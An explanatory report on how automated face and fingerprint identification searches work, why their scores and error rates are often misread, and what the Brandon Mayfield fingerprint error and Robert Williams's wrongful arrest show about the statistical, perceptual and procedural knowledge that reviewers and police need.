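# What human reviewers of automated identification systems need to know, and how to test whether they know it

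## How an automated identification search works and who relies on it

In an automated identification search, a computer compares an image of an unknown person, usually a face or a fingerprint, with a database of images of known people. Police forces use these searches to identify people from security footage or crime-scene fingerprints, and to find wanted people in crowds. Border agencies run related checks on travellers. The software ranks the database entries by resemblance, and a person then reviews the result before anyone acts on it.

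In the first face recognition systems, human experts had to mark the landmarks of each face by hand before the computer could compare anything. Woodrow Bledsoe, who began the work in the mid-1960s, called his a "man-machine" system for this reason, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Software now does all of that work. Since 2014 most developers have built it on neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of labelled photographs to distinguish differences that matter to identity from those caused by lighting or a turned head. With good photographs, the leading algorithms of 2023 searched mugshots of 12 million people and returned the right entry in 99.9% of searches for people who were in the database. Accuracy drops sharply on a grainy frame from a shop camera, and agencies rely on human reviewers to catch the mistakes.

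### The search, step by step

Suppose a shop's camera records a theft and nobody recognises the thief. An officer picks out a frame that shows his face, called the probe image. The database of known people is called the gallery. For police in England and Wales, the gallery is the Police National Database. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says it holds more than 16.5 million facial records, while Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report more than 19 million custody photographs.

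The software finds the face in the probe image, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A neural network turns this small picture into a list of numbers called a template. Every gallery entry already has a template. To compare two faces, the software treats their templates as points in space and converts the distance between them into a similarity score. A higher score means a closer resemblance.

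The score is easy to misread. Each developer picks its own scale, and no standard governs what a value means. Many use 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, but the National Academies list others that run from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3. So a score of 0.6, which POST gives as the cut-off in some British live systems, does not mean there is a 60% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* warns that "AI systems produce probabilities, and people treat them as certainties", but face search scores are not even probabilities. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a blurred photograph of the right person can score as low as a sharp photograph of a stranger.

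An agency can set a threshold, a score above which the software reports a possible match. A false match, or false positive, occurs when the software reports images of two different people as a possible match. A miss, or false negative, occurs when it fails to report two images of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a guide for the public, leaves it to the police to choose the balance between the two errors.

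In criminal investigations, though, police usually set no threshold. The software returns a candidate list, which is a fixed number of the most similar gallery entries in order of score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests this software, describes this in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) as a threshold of zero and calls it "investigation"; it calls a search with any higher threshold "identification". If the list has fifty places, the software fills it with fifty faces, even when the person police are looking for is not in the gallery. The National Academies put the software's false positive rate in this configuration at 100%, so the reviewer never sees an empty result that would suggest the person is missing from the gallery.

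The reviewer is the person who checks the list of candidate faces that a search returns. In Britain this is a specially trained operator, but the National Academies note that reviewers elsewhere may have no training and may be working under time pressure. Face examiners, who compare faces feature by feature and report a reasoned conclusion, are a separate profession. To avoid a false match, the reviewer must reject every wrong face on the list, so the risk of a mistake grows with the length of the list. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a stranger 1% of the time and each judgement is independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in a list of fifty strangers is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

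When the reviewer settles on a candidate, an investigator receives the name as an investigative lead, which justifies further enquiry but does not itself prove identity or justify an arrest. The investigator looks for other evidence and may ask a judge for a warrant. A prosecutor decides whether to charge, and a court may eventually weigh the identification. Everyone who handles the case learns the name, but some may not see the probe image or the other candidates, or learn of the reviewer's doubts.

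The search described here is retrospective, meaning that police run it after the event. It is also one-to-many, unlike the one-to-one checks in phones and passport gates, which compare a face with a single stored picture of the person the user claims to be. Because a one-to-many search compares the face with every entry in a gallery, each entry is another opportunity for a false match.

Live search is also one-to-many. Cameras scan everyone who walks past and compare them with a short watchlist of people the police want to find, and officers nearby receive an alert within moments if a match passes the threshold. Britain also has an in-between form, in which an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and searches for the face on a phone. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, explains why the difference between live and retrospective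 search matters for evidence. Live search may help police locate a person whose identity they know and for whom they already hold a warrant, whereas retrospective search may supply the first name anyone has suggested for an unknown offender. An officer can often clear up a false live match on the spot by asking the person who he is. Giving a genuine name and address does not clear up a false retrospective match, so the person has to show that he was somewhere else on the day.

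### Who acts on a match, and what they need to know

Officers make most of the decisions in this chain. A reviewer decides whether two pictures show the same person, a patrol officer decides whether to stop someone, and an investigator decides whether a lead has enough support to seek a warrant. Judges decide whether to sign the warrant and, later, how much weight to give the match.

Developers help determine what everyone else sees by fixing the scale of the score and often recommending a threshold. The agency that runs the system makes the final decision on the threshold and the length of the list. These settings are policy choices as well as engineering ones. According to Wilding and Boffey, British police forces complained that a more accurate version of their national search produced fewer potential suspects, and they successfully lobbied to use the less accurate one.

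The last group is those who use a match later, such as prosecutors, defence lawyers and police in other places, who decide whether to rely on a result they did not see produced. In 2021 officers in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams on a warrant from Maryland, after a face search had wrongly linked her to a bank fraud. Her lawyers say that she had never been to Maryland and that she spent six months in jail before the case ended. According to Eurasia Review, the American Civil Liberties Union counts her as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after police relied on a mistaken face match. An officer who executes another state's warrant may not know that a face search led to it.

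These people need three kinds of knowledge. Statistical knowledge is understanding what a score or an error rate means. Perceptual knowledge is understanding what conclusions an image can support, starting with whether it is good enough to compare at all, which reviewers sometimes don't check. Legal and procedural knowledge is understanding what someone may do next on the basis of a match. A person can have one kind without the others. A reviewer may be excellent at comparing faces but not know what a score of 0.6 means, and a judge may know the law of arrest thoroughly without ever having seen a candidate list.

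### Errors per face, per alert and per comparison

With statistical knowledge, much of the trouble lies in denominators. A recent police trial shows how far apart two honest error rates can be.

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, the Western Australia Police Force ran live face recognition from marked vehicles 100 times at 43 locations. The system compared passers-by with an alert list of people who were wanted, missing or under legal restrictions. The list held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the results for the first three months, and the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* now gives the final totals. POST reports 2024–25 figures for London's Metropolitan Police,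 which are useful for comparison.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of faces | Wrong, as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months (Qazinform) | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial (Western Australia Police Force) | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 (POST) | not given | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

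The police published the percentages of faces. The percentages of alerts follow by division. Both are correct, and they answer different people's questions. A passer-by wants to know how likely the system is to flag him by mistake, and for the whole trial the answer is about once in 153,000 faces. An officer looking at an alert wants to know how likely this alert is to be wrong, and the answer is about one in 32. Anyone who carries the first figure over to the second question understates the risk by a factor of more than 4,000. (Nine is also a small count. The same trial run again could easily produce five wrong alerts or fifteen.)

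A third denominator is the number of comparisons. Checking 1.38 million faces against a list of 4,000 people takes about 5.5 billion comparisons, so nine errors come to roughly one in 600 million. This corresponds to the false match rate in its technical sense, the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* uses the same term for the 0.00065%, which is a rate per face. A true false match rate of 0.00065% against a list of 4,000 would have produced some 36,000 false alerts. British testers avoid this confusion by using a separate term for the rate per face, the false positive identification rate. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* defines it in terms of whether a person who is not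 on the watchlist would be identified as someone who is.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, a critic of the trial, would use another denominator, the 122 people police arrested. He argued that nobody will know the error rate until the courts have dealt with their cases, and that if half of them escape conviction the rate will be 50%. This confuses identity with guilt, because a man whom the cameras recognise correctly and a jury then acquits is not a false match. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, makes the better complaint that police deployments yield little audited data, and the count of nine does come from the police force itself.

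That count also excludes misses, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past without setting off an alert. To measure misses, a tester needs known-answer cases, whose right answers the tester knows in advance but withholds from the person or system being tested. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has tested the live system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. According to the UK government guide, the software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone who was not on it, with 10,000 images on the list.

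Even with those two rates fixed, how far to trust an alert depends on the base rate, the share of people passing the cameras who are on the watchlist. If 60,000 people pass, a rate of 1 in 6,000 means about ten false alerts. If 100 of those people are on the watchlist, the software picks out 89 of them, and about one alert in ten is wrong. If only ten are on it, the software picks out nine, and more than half of the alerts are wrong, even though the software, settings and officers are the same. A difference in base rates is one of several possible reasons why an alert in London proved wrong less often than one in Perth.

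Police arrested none of the nine people whom the Western Australian system wrongly flagged. Commissioner Col Blanch, whom Infobae quotes in *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), said that each wrong alert ended in a conversation and some questions. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre replied that every mismatch is a real person whom police may detain or question because an algorithm erred. Being stopped in the street is certainly a harm, but under a Western Australia Police Force rule, an alert is not, by itself, grounds to arrest or to exercise any police power. Without that rule, an officer who knew that 97 alerts in 100 were right might reasonably think one was enough for an arrest. The rule probably protected those nine people more than any understanding of error rates did, though it also helped that each of them was there and able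 to answer.

### What a larger gallery does

Retrospective searches use far larger galleries, which produce more false matches per search at the same false match rate. If a gallery holds 10 million people and the software has a false match rate of one in a million, each search makes 10 million comparisons and returns about ten false matches on average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and a 90% chance that the software reports him if he is. Each search then returns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true matches, so about 4% of all matches (0.45 out of 10.45) are correct.

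Changing only the size of the gallery gives this:

| People in gallery | False matches per search | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 31% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 4% |

An investigator who learned to trust the system on a county's mugshots would be wrong to trust it as much on a national database, even though the software is the same. Even if the culprit is certain to be in the database, only about 8% of the matches from a search of 10 million people are correct.

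For simplicity, the example assumes one image per person and the same false match rate for every pair of strangers. In reality, relatives and twins falsely match far more often, and for some algorithms the National Academies report false match rates that differ between demographic groups by factors of ten to a thousand. The 50% chance that the gallery contains the culprit is a guess, though a real agency rarely has anything better. The table also uses 50% for every gallery size, but a bigger gallery is more likely to contain the culprit, which is why agencies want one. The false match rate of one in a million is a round number. The British live test used a much stricter setting, which works out to about one false match in 60 million comparisons.

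The example also assumes a fixed threshold, but an agency could raise it, and the increase need not be large. The National Academies compare the best score from any stranger to the height of the tallest person in a sample. The tallest of 10,000 people is taller than the tallest of 1,000, but not by much. A higher threshold causes more misses, however, and no threshold solves the problem of identical twins, who make up about 0.4% of US births.

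The most important assumption is that all matches count equally. Real software ranks them, and with a decent photograph the culprit usually comes first. But even if he came first whenever the software found him, the top candidate would be right in only 45% of searches, so a reviewer who always accepted the first face would be wrong more often than right. In nearly all the other searches, an innocent person would be at the top because the culprit was missing from the gallery or the software missed him. According to the National Academies, the main source of false matches is that the person in the probe image is not in the database. The scores may hint at this when the probe image is sharp, but true and false matches score similarly when it is poor.

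### Automation bias

Agencies answer most of these worries by pointing to human review. The UK government promises that "no decisions will be made by the algorithm" in a new national search service, because trained operators will make their own. This is formally true, but the operators see only the few faces that the software ranked highest out of millions, in ranked order.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a face search, the score is an obvious source of this bias. The National Academies warn that treating the score as proof of a "strong" match can prejudice an operator's review of the images. Measuring how often reviewers defer to the software requires experiments.

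A second difficulty resembles automation bias but would remain even if every reviewer were perfectly sceptical. The software selects candidates because they look like the person in the probe image. A reviewer who then sees the resemblance has learned little, because it would be there whether the match was right or wrong. The reviewer adds something only by using information the software did not, such as a mole that is visible in a large photograph but lost at 112 pixels. The same limit applies to people later in the investigation. Eurasia Review points out that if detectives show a witness the candidate's photograph and the witness picks it out, the case has not automatically gained a second, independent reason for suspicion, because the software's choice determined whom the witness was asked to consider.

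## The Mayfield fingerprint error of 2004

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, because its examiners believed he had left a fingerprint on a bag of detonators in Spain. The print belonged to someone else. The US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, interviewed about 70 people and had outside experts examine the prints ridge by ridge. Its report, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), is an unusually detailed account of how skilled reviewers came to accept a false match.

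### The search and the match

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a stolen van near one of the stations, with a blue plastic bag of detonators inside. They sent images of several fingerprints to the FBI through Interpol. The print that became the basis of the case was a latent print from the bag. A latent print is one that a person leaves on an object by touching it.

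According to the report's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI Laboratory's fingerprint unit, ran the print through the Integrated Automated Fingerprint Identification System (IAFIS), which held the prints of more than 47 million people. He searched three files: people with arrest records, people with military or government service, and suspected terrorists. Each search returned up to 20 candidates. Green found no match among the candidates from the service and terrorist files, but the fourth candidate from the arrest file looked to him like a match.

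The fourth candidate was Mayfield. Police had arrested him in 1985, when he was a teenager, on a car burglary charge that was later dismissed. When Green made his decision, he could see only the candidate's identification number and that the print came from a left index finger. He followed the unit's usual practice and did not compare the rest of the list once he had settled on a match.

The FBI required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, a chief in the unit, picked John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience, and Massey confirmed the match on 19 March. Wieners also agreed, without doing a full examination. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match anything in Mayfield's known prints, and Wieners later said that this gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that this part came from a separate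 touch. Two colleagues who looked at the prints informally also noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had, and the other thought he might have mentioned his concerns in passing. The examiners made no written record of the differences at the time.

### The Spanish objection and the withdrawal

By the end of 19 March, FBI agents were watching Mayfield around the clock. They learned that he was a Muslim, that his wife came from Egypt and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found no sign of recent foreign travel and nothing that tied him to the bombings.

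On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Two days later the FBI Laboratory told investigators it was "absolutely confident" in the match, before it had learned the reasons for the Spanish result. The Spanish police had found differences in the number of ridges between two points and in the size of a small ridge, both in the upper left area that had troubled Wieners. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the FBI's reasoning, and the Spanish police agreed to look again. But an FBI affidavit claimed that everyone at the meeting had accepted the FBI's finding, the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ignored Spain's Doubt on Fingerprint* reported.

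The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, a person whose testimony a court may need. The court then appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, whom many in the profession considered a leader. Moses testified on 19 May. According to *More than Zero* (2012), an account of fingerprint errors, he called the comparison "quite difficult" but said the print was Mayfield's. By the next day the Spanish police had told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and the court released Mayfield to home detention. He had spent 14 days in custody, according to a 2011 follow-up by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

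The FBI withdrew its identification of Mayfield on 24 May and apologised, but it did not clear him outright. Its examiners declared the print of "no value" for identification, which left open the possibility that he had made it. The Laboratory named Daoud as the source in July.

### How a database search finds look-alikes

Fingerprint examiners rely mainly on the places where a ridge ends or splits in two. Ten such features in the Madrid print lined up with both men's fingers in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The report's chapter on causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, cites no systematic study of how rare this is, but no previously published pair of look-alike prints had more than eight or nine features in common. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people who shared even eight. Many American laboratories informally treated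 eight as enough.

The coincidence is less surprising given how the FBI found Mayfield. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so the search could return only wrong answers. Suppose that one person in 20 million has a finger this similar (the figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one). If detectives had suspected Mayfield for some other reason, he would have been very unlikely to have such a finger by chance. But a database of 47 million people would contain two or three such people on average, so the resemblance was much weaker evidence against a man found by searching it.

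The examiners' experience may therefore have misled them. An informal standard of eight features could work well for decades if examiners mostly compared a crime-scene print with the fingers of a few suspects, whom detectives had picked for reasons unrelated to fingerprints. A search of millions of people can turn up the rare person who meets that standard but did not leave the print. All four men who endorsed the match were skilled at comparing ridges, but they also needed to understand how the search had selected Mayfield.

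Ken Smith, a US Postal Inspection Service examiner, offered some support for this from other cases. He had spent 14 years on a professional board that investigated mistaken identifications, and he recalled 25 to 30 of them, all but one involving candidates from a computer search. But he was speaking from memory, and it is impossible to say how much riskier identifications from searches were without knowing what share of all identifications they made up.

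### Reasoning backwards from the known print

Mayfield's print shared ten features with the Madrid print, which made him a plausible candidate, but Green's chart of the match showed 15. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. In the Madrid print they were blurred or ambiguous marks, two of them at its outer edge. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that Green had seen them only because Mayfield's clear, inked print suggested that they should be there.

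The standard method for comparing fingerprints is supposed to keep the known print from influencing how an examiner reads the unclear one. The examiner first analyses the unclear print alone and decides which features are real. He then compares it with the known print and evaluates the result, and a second examiner verifies his conclusion. If the first examiner revises his reading of the unclear print to fit the known one, some of the agreement between the two prints will come from his revision.

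Green's coding for the computer search preserved a record of what he had seen before he looked at Mayfield's print. He had marked seven features. Afterwards he changed his reading of five, moving one by a single ridge and changing the type of the other four. Daoud's prints later revealed the correct types:

| Feature on Green's chart | Before seeing Mayfield's print | After seeing it | On Daoud's finger |
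|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Split | Ending | Split |
| 5 | Split | Ending | Ending |
| 12 | Split | Ending | Split |
| 13 | Ending | Split | Ending |

Of the five revisions, only the change to feature 5 was an improvement. The other four, including the one that moved a feature, replaced a correct reading with a wrong one. Green told investigators that he routinely ignored his original coding when he reached the comparison stage, which no FBI rule forbade.

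The examiners read smaller details in the same way. They relied on tiny dots and pores, which vary even between prints from one finger. Wieners found a pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots appeared on only one of Mayfield's known prints and were missing from another the Army had taken the same day. Similar specks that did not match Mayfield were all over the Madrid print, and there is no evidence that anyone thought they needed explaining. Another FBI unit chief rated the print's clarity at two or three out of ten and found no usable detail of this kind in it.

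Under the profession's rule, a single difference that an examiner cannot explain rules out an identification. The rule did not prevent this error because the examiners had an explanation for each difference. Some of the explanations were plausible individually, but together they required several coincidences, beginning with the separate touch in the upper left.

### Why the verifications added little

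Three people endorsed Green's conclusion, and all of them knew it before giving their own. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him. Massey refused to be interviewed and left no notes, so nobody can say what influenced him. Colleagues insisted that he would not have deferred to another examiner, and he did wait for Mayfield's original inked prints.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. One of its reasons was that Moses, who did not work for the FBI and was free to disagree, made the same mistake. But in a later talk about his error, Moses described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so although he worked outside the FBI, he too knew its answer when he compared the prints.

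The unit's record gives more cause for doubt. Wieners had been a chief since 2001, and his unit had made thousands of identifications in that time without any dispute between examiner and verifier reaching him. The first examiners may have been extremely careful because they knew someone would check their work, or the verifiers may have almost never rejected an identification.

Hiding Green's conclusion from a verifier would have removed one source of error, but the two prints would still have looked alike. The verifier would still have compared Mayfield's print with the one from Madrid and seen the same ten features, though he would have had a better chance of noticing that the other five were not there.

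### The search, the examiners or the context

The FBI first blamed the digital image that Spain had sent, but few experts accepted this explanation. The image's resolution was higher than the 1,000 pixels per inch that the unit preferred, and the Inspector General's consultants could identify Daoud from the same file.

In June 2004 the FBI brought in seven outside fingerprint experts for two days. The panel faulted Green for searching before he had fully analysed the print, and thought that the power of a computer match and the pressure of a famous case had then biased him. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, which had more time and more documents, disagreed about the computer and the pressure. Green had searched at least seven other prints under the same pressure in the same investigation without declaring a match. He also chose the software's fourth candidate, and an examiner with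 too much faith in the software would have been more likely to choose the first.

That is good evidence against simple automation bias, though it doesn't clear the search of having supplied the look-alike.

In other cases, the ranking itself does influence examiners. Dror and Wertheim tested this with 23 working fingerprint examiners in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. (AFIS is the general name for automated fingerprint search systems.) They slipped 3,680 candidate lists into the examiners' normal casework, 160 per examiner. The lists averaged 15 prints each, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists contained the true match, and the researchers varied its position. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong person, the print they chose was more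 likely to be near the top, even when the right one was further down.

An examiner has some reason to favour the top of a list, since the software usually puts the true match there. But he may then count the ranking twice, once when he decides where to look and again when he decides what he sees. Shuffling the list would prevent this but slow the work. The experiment does not prove that ranking misled Green, although fourth out of 20 is still fairly high.

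Information about a case can also change what examiners see. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes an experiment that Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, had earlier run with Dave Charlton, a veteran examiner. They gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years before, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Four of the five no longer called it a match. Five people are too few to give a rate, but the experiment shows that the same expert can reach a different answer from the same prints.

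The Laboratory did not know Mayfield's religion when it made the match, so his religion cannot have caused the original error. By the time the Spanish police objected, however, the examiners had heard about his faith and his clients. Wieners conceded that they might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", an inoffensive character from American advertising. Agents had gathered this information about Mayfield only because of the fingerprint match, and it then made the match harder to question.

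### What the FBI changed

The outside panel wanted examiners to document each step, including every discrepancy and its explanation, and some verifiers to work without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. The Laboratory set up internal teams to review its procedures, documentation, verification and training. The official in charge of the fingerprint units told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that she would see all of their recommendations carried out. The Laboratory also re-examined death penalty cases and earlier identifications from IAFIS searches of digital images.

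The Inspector General thought that Green would probably have avoided the error if he had recorded which features were clear in the Madrid print before he compared it with Mayfield's. His office also asked for firmer criteria on how much agreement is enough for an identification, and for wider use of "inconclusive" as a finding. FBI examiners who could neither identify nor exclude a suspect usually declared the print of no value and did not tell investigators about the suspect. In a terrorism case, this practice gave an examiner a reason to call a doubtful resemblance an identification.

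The FBI has since replaced IAFIS with a more accurate system. *Next Generation Identification system* reports that examiners now compare fewer candidates per search because of the FBI's internal tests. The tests also showed that the best sign that the top candidate was the right one was a large gap between its score and the second candidate's. A list of three would have left Mayfield out, but it would not protect someone whose finger is the closest in the database to a print that somebody else left. Years after Mayfield's arrest, Dror and Wertheim found that fingerprint examiners still had no guidelines on whether to demand more agreement from a candidate selected by a search than from a suspect found by detectives.

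## The arrest of Robert Williams and Detroit's new rules

On 9 January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in a Detroit suburb for a theft that another man had committed, after a facial recognition search produced his name. The Detroit officer who sought the warrant had been a detective for about five weeks when he took over the case, while the FBI examiners who misidentified Brandon Mayfield had decades of experience.

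Williams sued, and the lawsuit made public much of what the people who handled the match knew at the time. His lawyers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the University of Michigan, give his account in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). No trial tested their allegations because the city settled without admitting liability. They also paid Perry Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, for an expert opinion. His *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023) cites the officers' sworn testimony. The examiner who ran the search describes it under oath in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023).

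### The search

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Detroit shop owned by the watchmaker Shinola. He was inside for two minutes. The cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, mostly from behind, and the brim of a baseball cap shaded his face. A salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light.

The police did nothing for five months. In March 2019 a detective, Levan Adams, asked for a face search, and a Detroit analyst passed the request to the Michigan State Police. Jennifer Coulson, an examiner there, chose one of three stills, cropped other people out of it and ran it through three algorithms. Two of them searched the state's driving licence photographs and mugshots, 49 million in all according to Criminal Legal News.

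| Algorithm | Photographs searched | Candidates returned | Williams's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank One | State collection | 243 | Ninth |
| NEC | State collection | 243 | Not on the list |
| FBI | FBI collection | None | None |

Coulson knew that NEC's software had left Williams out. Asked what she did with that information, she answered, "Nothing." No protocol required her to do anything, and she did not ask why the FBI search had returned no results.

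Two algorithms had searched the same photographs, and only one had found Williams similar enough to list. The photograph it found was from an expired licence. The state also held a newer one, which according to the ACLU did not come up as a likely match. Both omissions should have lowered confidence in him as a candidate, though they did not prove him innocent, because software may also fail to list the right person when the image is poor.

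Coulson compared faces feature by feature. She usually examined about the first 25 candidates when the probe image was sharp, and about 150 when it was poor. She could not remember how many she examined this time, or whether she carried on after reaching Williams. She knew the list ran from most to least similar, but said she did not look at the similarity score directly below each photograph.

When asked which similarities had persuaded her, she named more than a dozen, including the tips of his ears, the shape of his nostrils and the thickness of his cheeks. That is a long list for an image that the state police had rated "poor", according to Tarrant. She may have seen some of these features in the shop's image only because the licence photograph showed them clearly, as happened with Mayfield's fingerprint.

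A senior colleague, Angela Yankowski, then reviewed the result and agreed. She saw only Coulson's report on Williams, without the other candidates, so she could not have noticed that he was ninth on one list and missing from the other.

The report that reached Detroit on 11 March carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest. It did not include Williams's score or the other candidates. The state police kept a second report, which recorded that the image quality was poor and that Williams had appeared on only one list. They did not routinely send such reports to the force that had requested the search.

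### The line-up, the warrant and the arrest

The lead went unused for two months. Then Katherine Johnston, who investigated thefts for Shinola's security contractor, complained to a police lieutenant that the case had made no progress despite a facial recognition "hit". The lieutenant knew that Shinola did not expect its staff to help with prosecutions, which left nobody to identify the thief in court. She still assigned the case to Donald Bussa, who had received no detective training.

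In June, Bussa tried and failed to show photographs to the shop's staff. Johnston then asked to view the line-up herself. Bussa testified that a prosecutor, whose name he did not know, agreed to this by telephone. There is no record of the call, and Bussa did not remember telling the prosecutor that Johnston had been absent from the shop during the theft.

On 30 July Johnston looked at six photographs, one of them from Williams's current driving licence. She had seen the thief only on the security footage. A detective had already told her that there was a facial recognition match. Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stayed in the room. Johnston held a still from the footage beside the photographs to compare them, and picked Williams.

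Bussa wrote his request for a warrant the same day. He reported a "hit" and Johnston's identification, but did not make clear that she had only watched a video. A sergeant with an administrative job and no investigative experience approved the request, and a magistrate issued the warrant in August.

In September 2019 the Detroit police banned facial recognition searches for non-violent thefts. They did not review earlier cases, so the warrant stayed in force. Almost four months later, officers handcuffed Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he was held for about 30 hours.

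In the ACLU's account, when detectives finally questioned Williams, he held the still from the shop next to his face and told them he was not the man in it. They could see he was right but said they had no authority to let him go. He left on bail that evening. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later and reserved the right to bring it again.

### Which knowledge would have stopped the error

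The table follows the match from person to person. The last two columns are an interpretation of the testimony, not a court's findings.

| Who acted | What they knew | What they missed | Knowledge that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective Adams, who requested the search | What the footage looked like | The face was too dark and too well covered for a reliable search | Perceptual |
| Coulson, who ran it | Williams was on one list and missing from another | A search of millions finds close look-alikes even when the culprit is not among them | Statistical and perceptual |
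| Yankowski, who reviewed it | Coulson's choice | She could not check the choice properly without the other candidates | Procedural |
| The lieutenant, who assigned the case | There was a "hit" but no willing eyewitness | The case needed evidence of another kind | Legal and procedural |
| Detective Bussa, who sought the warrant | The match was only a lead | A line-up based on the match could not supply the missing evidence | All three |
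| Johnston, who viewed the line-up | The police had a match | Watching a video had not made her an eyewitness | Legal and procedural |
| The sergeant, who approved the request | What Bussa had written | The "hit" and the identification came from the same footage | Legal and procedural |
| The prosecutors and magistrate | What Bussa had written | Johnston had not been in the shop | Legal, but mainly fuller disclosure |

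A reviewer with perceptual knowledge could have ended the case earliest, before anyone on it had heard of Williams. Officers with legal and procedural knowledge could have ended it at several later points, even if everyone had wrongly believed that the two faces matched. For example, a sergeant can ask whether a witness was in the shop without understanding similarity scores.

Bussa's mistake shows why a written warning was not enough. According to Tarrant, Bussa knew the match alone did not give him probable cause and that he had to investigate further. But he thought a line-up counted as further investigation, and that a match and a line-up together justified an arrest. He knew the rule but not the reason for it, so he satisfied it with evidence that had the same weakness as the match.

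Others in the department also lacked statistical knowledge. In 2017 a Detroit sergeant asked how to explain the accuracy of a match, and an analyst suggested telling people that the candidate was in the top row, which had the "highest level of accuracy". Another analyst testified that he did not know what the similarity score meant. The head of the unit had to ask the state police about a score of 663, and learned that the scale went up to 1,000. Even Williams's lawyers misdescribe the score in their complaint, calling it the system's confidence that two photographs show the same person.

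Better understanding of the score might not have prevented Williams's arrest, however, because the score is a poor guide when the image is bad. His absence from NEC's list would have been more useful to Bussa, and so would an interview. Tarrant argues that Bussa should have invited Williams to one before seeking a warrant. There was no hurry, since the case was already seven months old when Bussa received it. In an interview, Williams could have said that he was driving home from work at the time of the theft, and Bussa could have compared the still with the man himself. Interviews would not clear every innocent suspect, because some look more like the culprit than Williams did and few people can prove where they were on an ordinary afternoon months earlier.

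### Why the line-up was not independent evidence

After the dismissal, the prosecutor explained that a witness from the shop had not been asked to view a line-up. Criminal Legal News reports that Williams might face the charge again if that witness picked him. A line-up with that witness would have corrected the most obvious fault in Johnston's, since the new witness would have seen the thief. But an honest eyewitness could easily have picked Williams too.

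Line-ups work best when detectives suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as fingerprints on the display case. If that suspect is innocent, he probably looks no more like the thief than the other men in the line-up do, so if the witness picks him, that is further evidence against him. A face search removes this safeguard because it selects people who resemble the thief. An innocent man selected this way probably looks more like the thief than anyone else in the line-up, and the witness may pick him for the same reason the software did.

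As an invented example, suppose that a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that an eyewitness picks the real culprit 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, a pick raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 92% (0.60 out of 0.65). But if the innocent suspect is a look-alike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, a pick raises it only to 55% (0.60 out of 1.10). The witness is equally sincere in both cases and may be equally confident.

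The ACLU of Maryland has used this argument to ask for a statewide rule that a line-up cannot count as the additional evidence needed after a match. The argument is based on reasoning rather than a measurement of how often witnesses pick look-alikes, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

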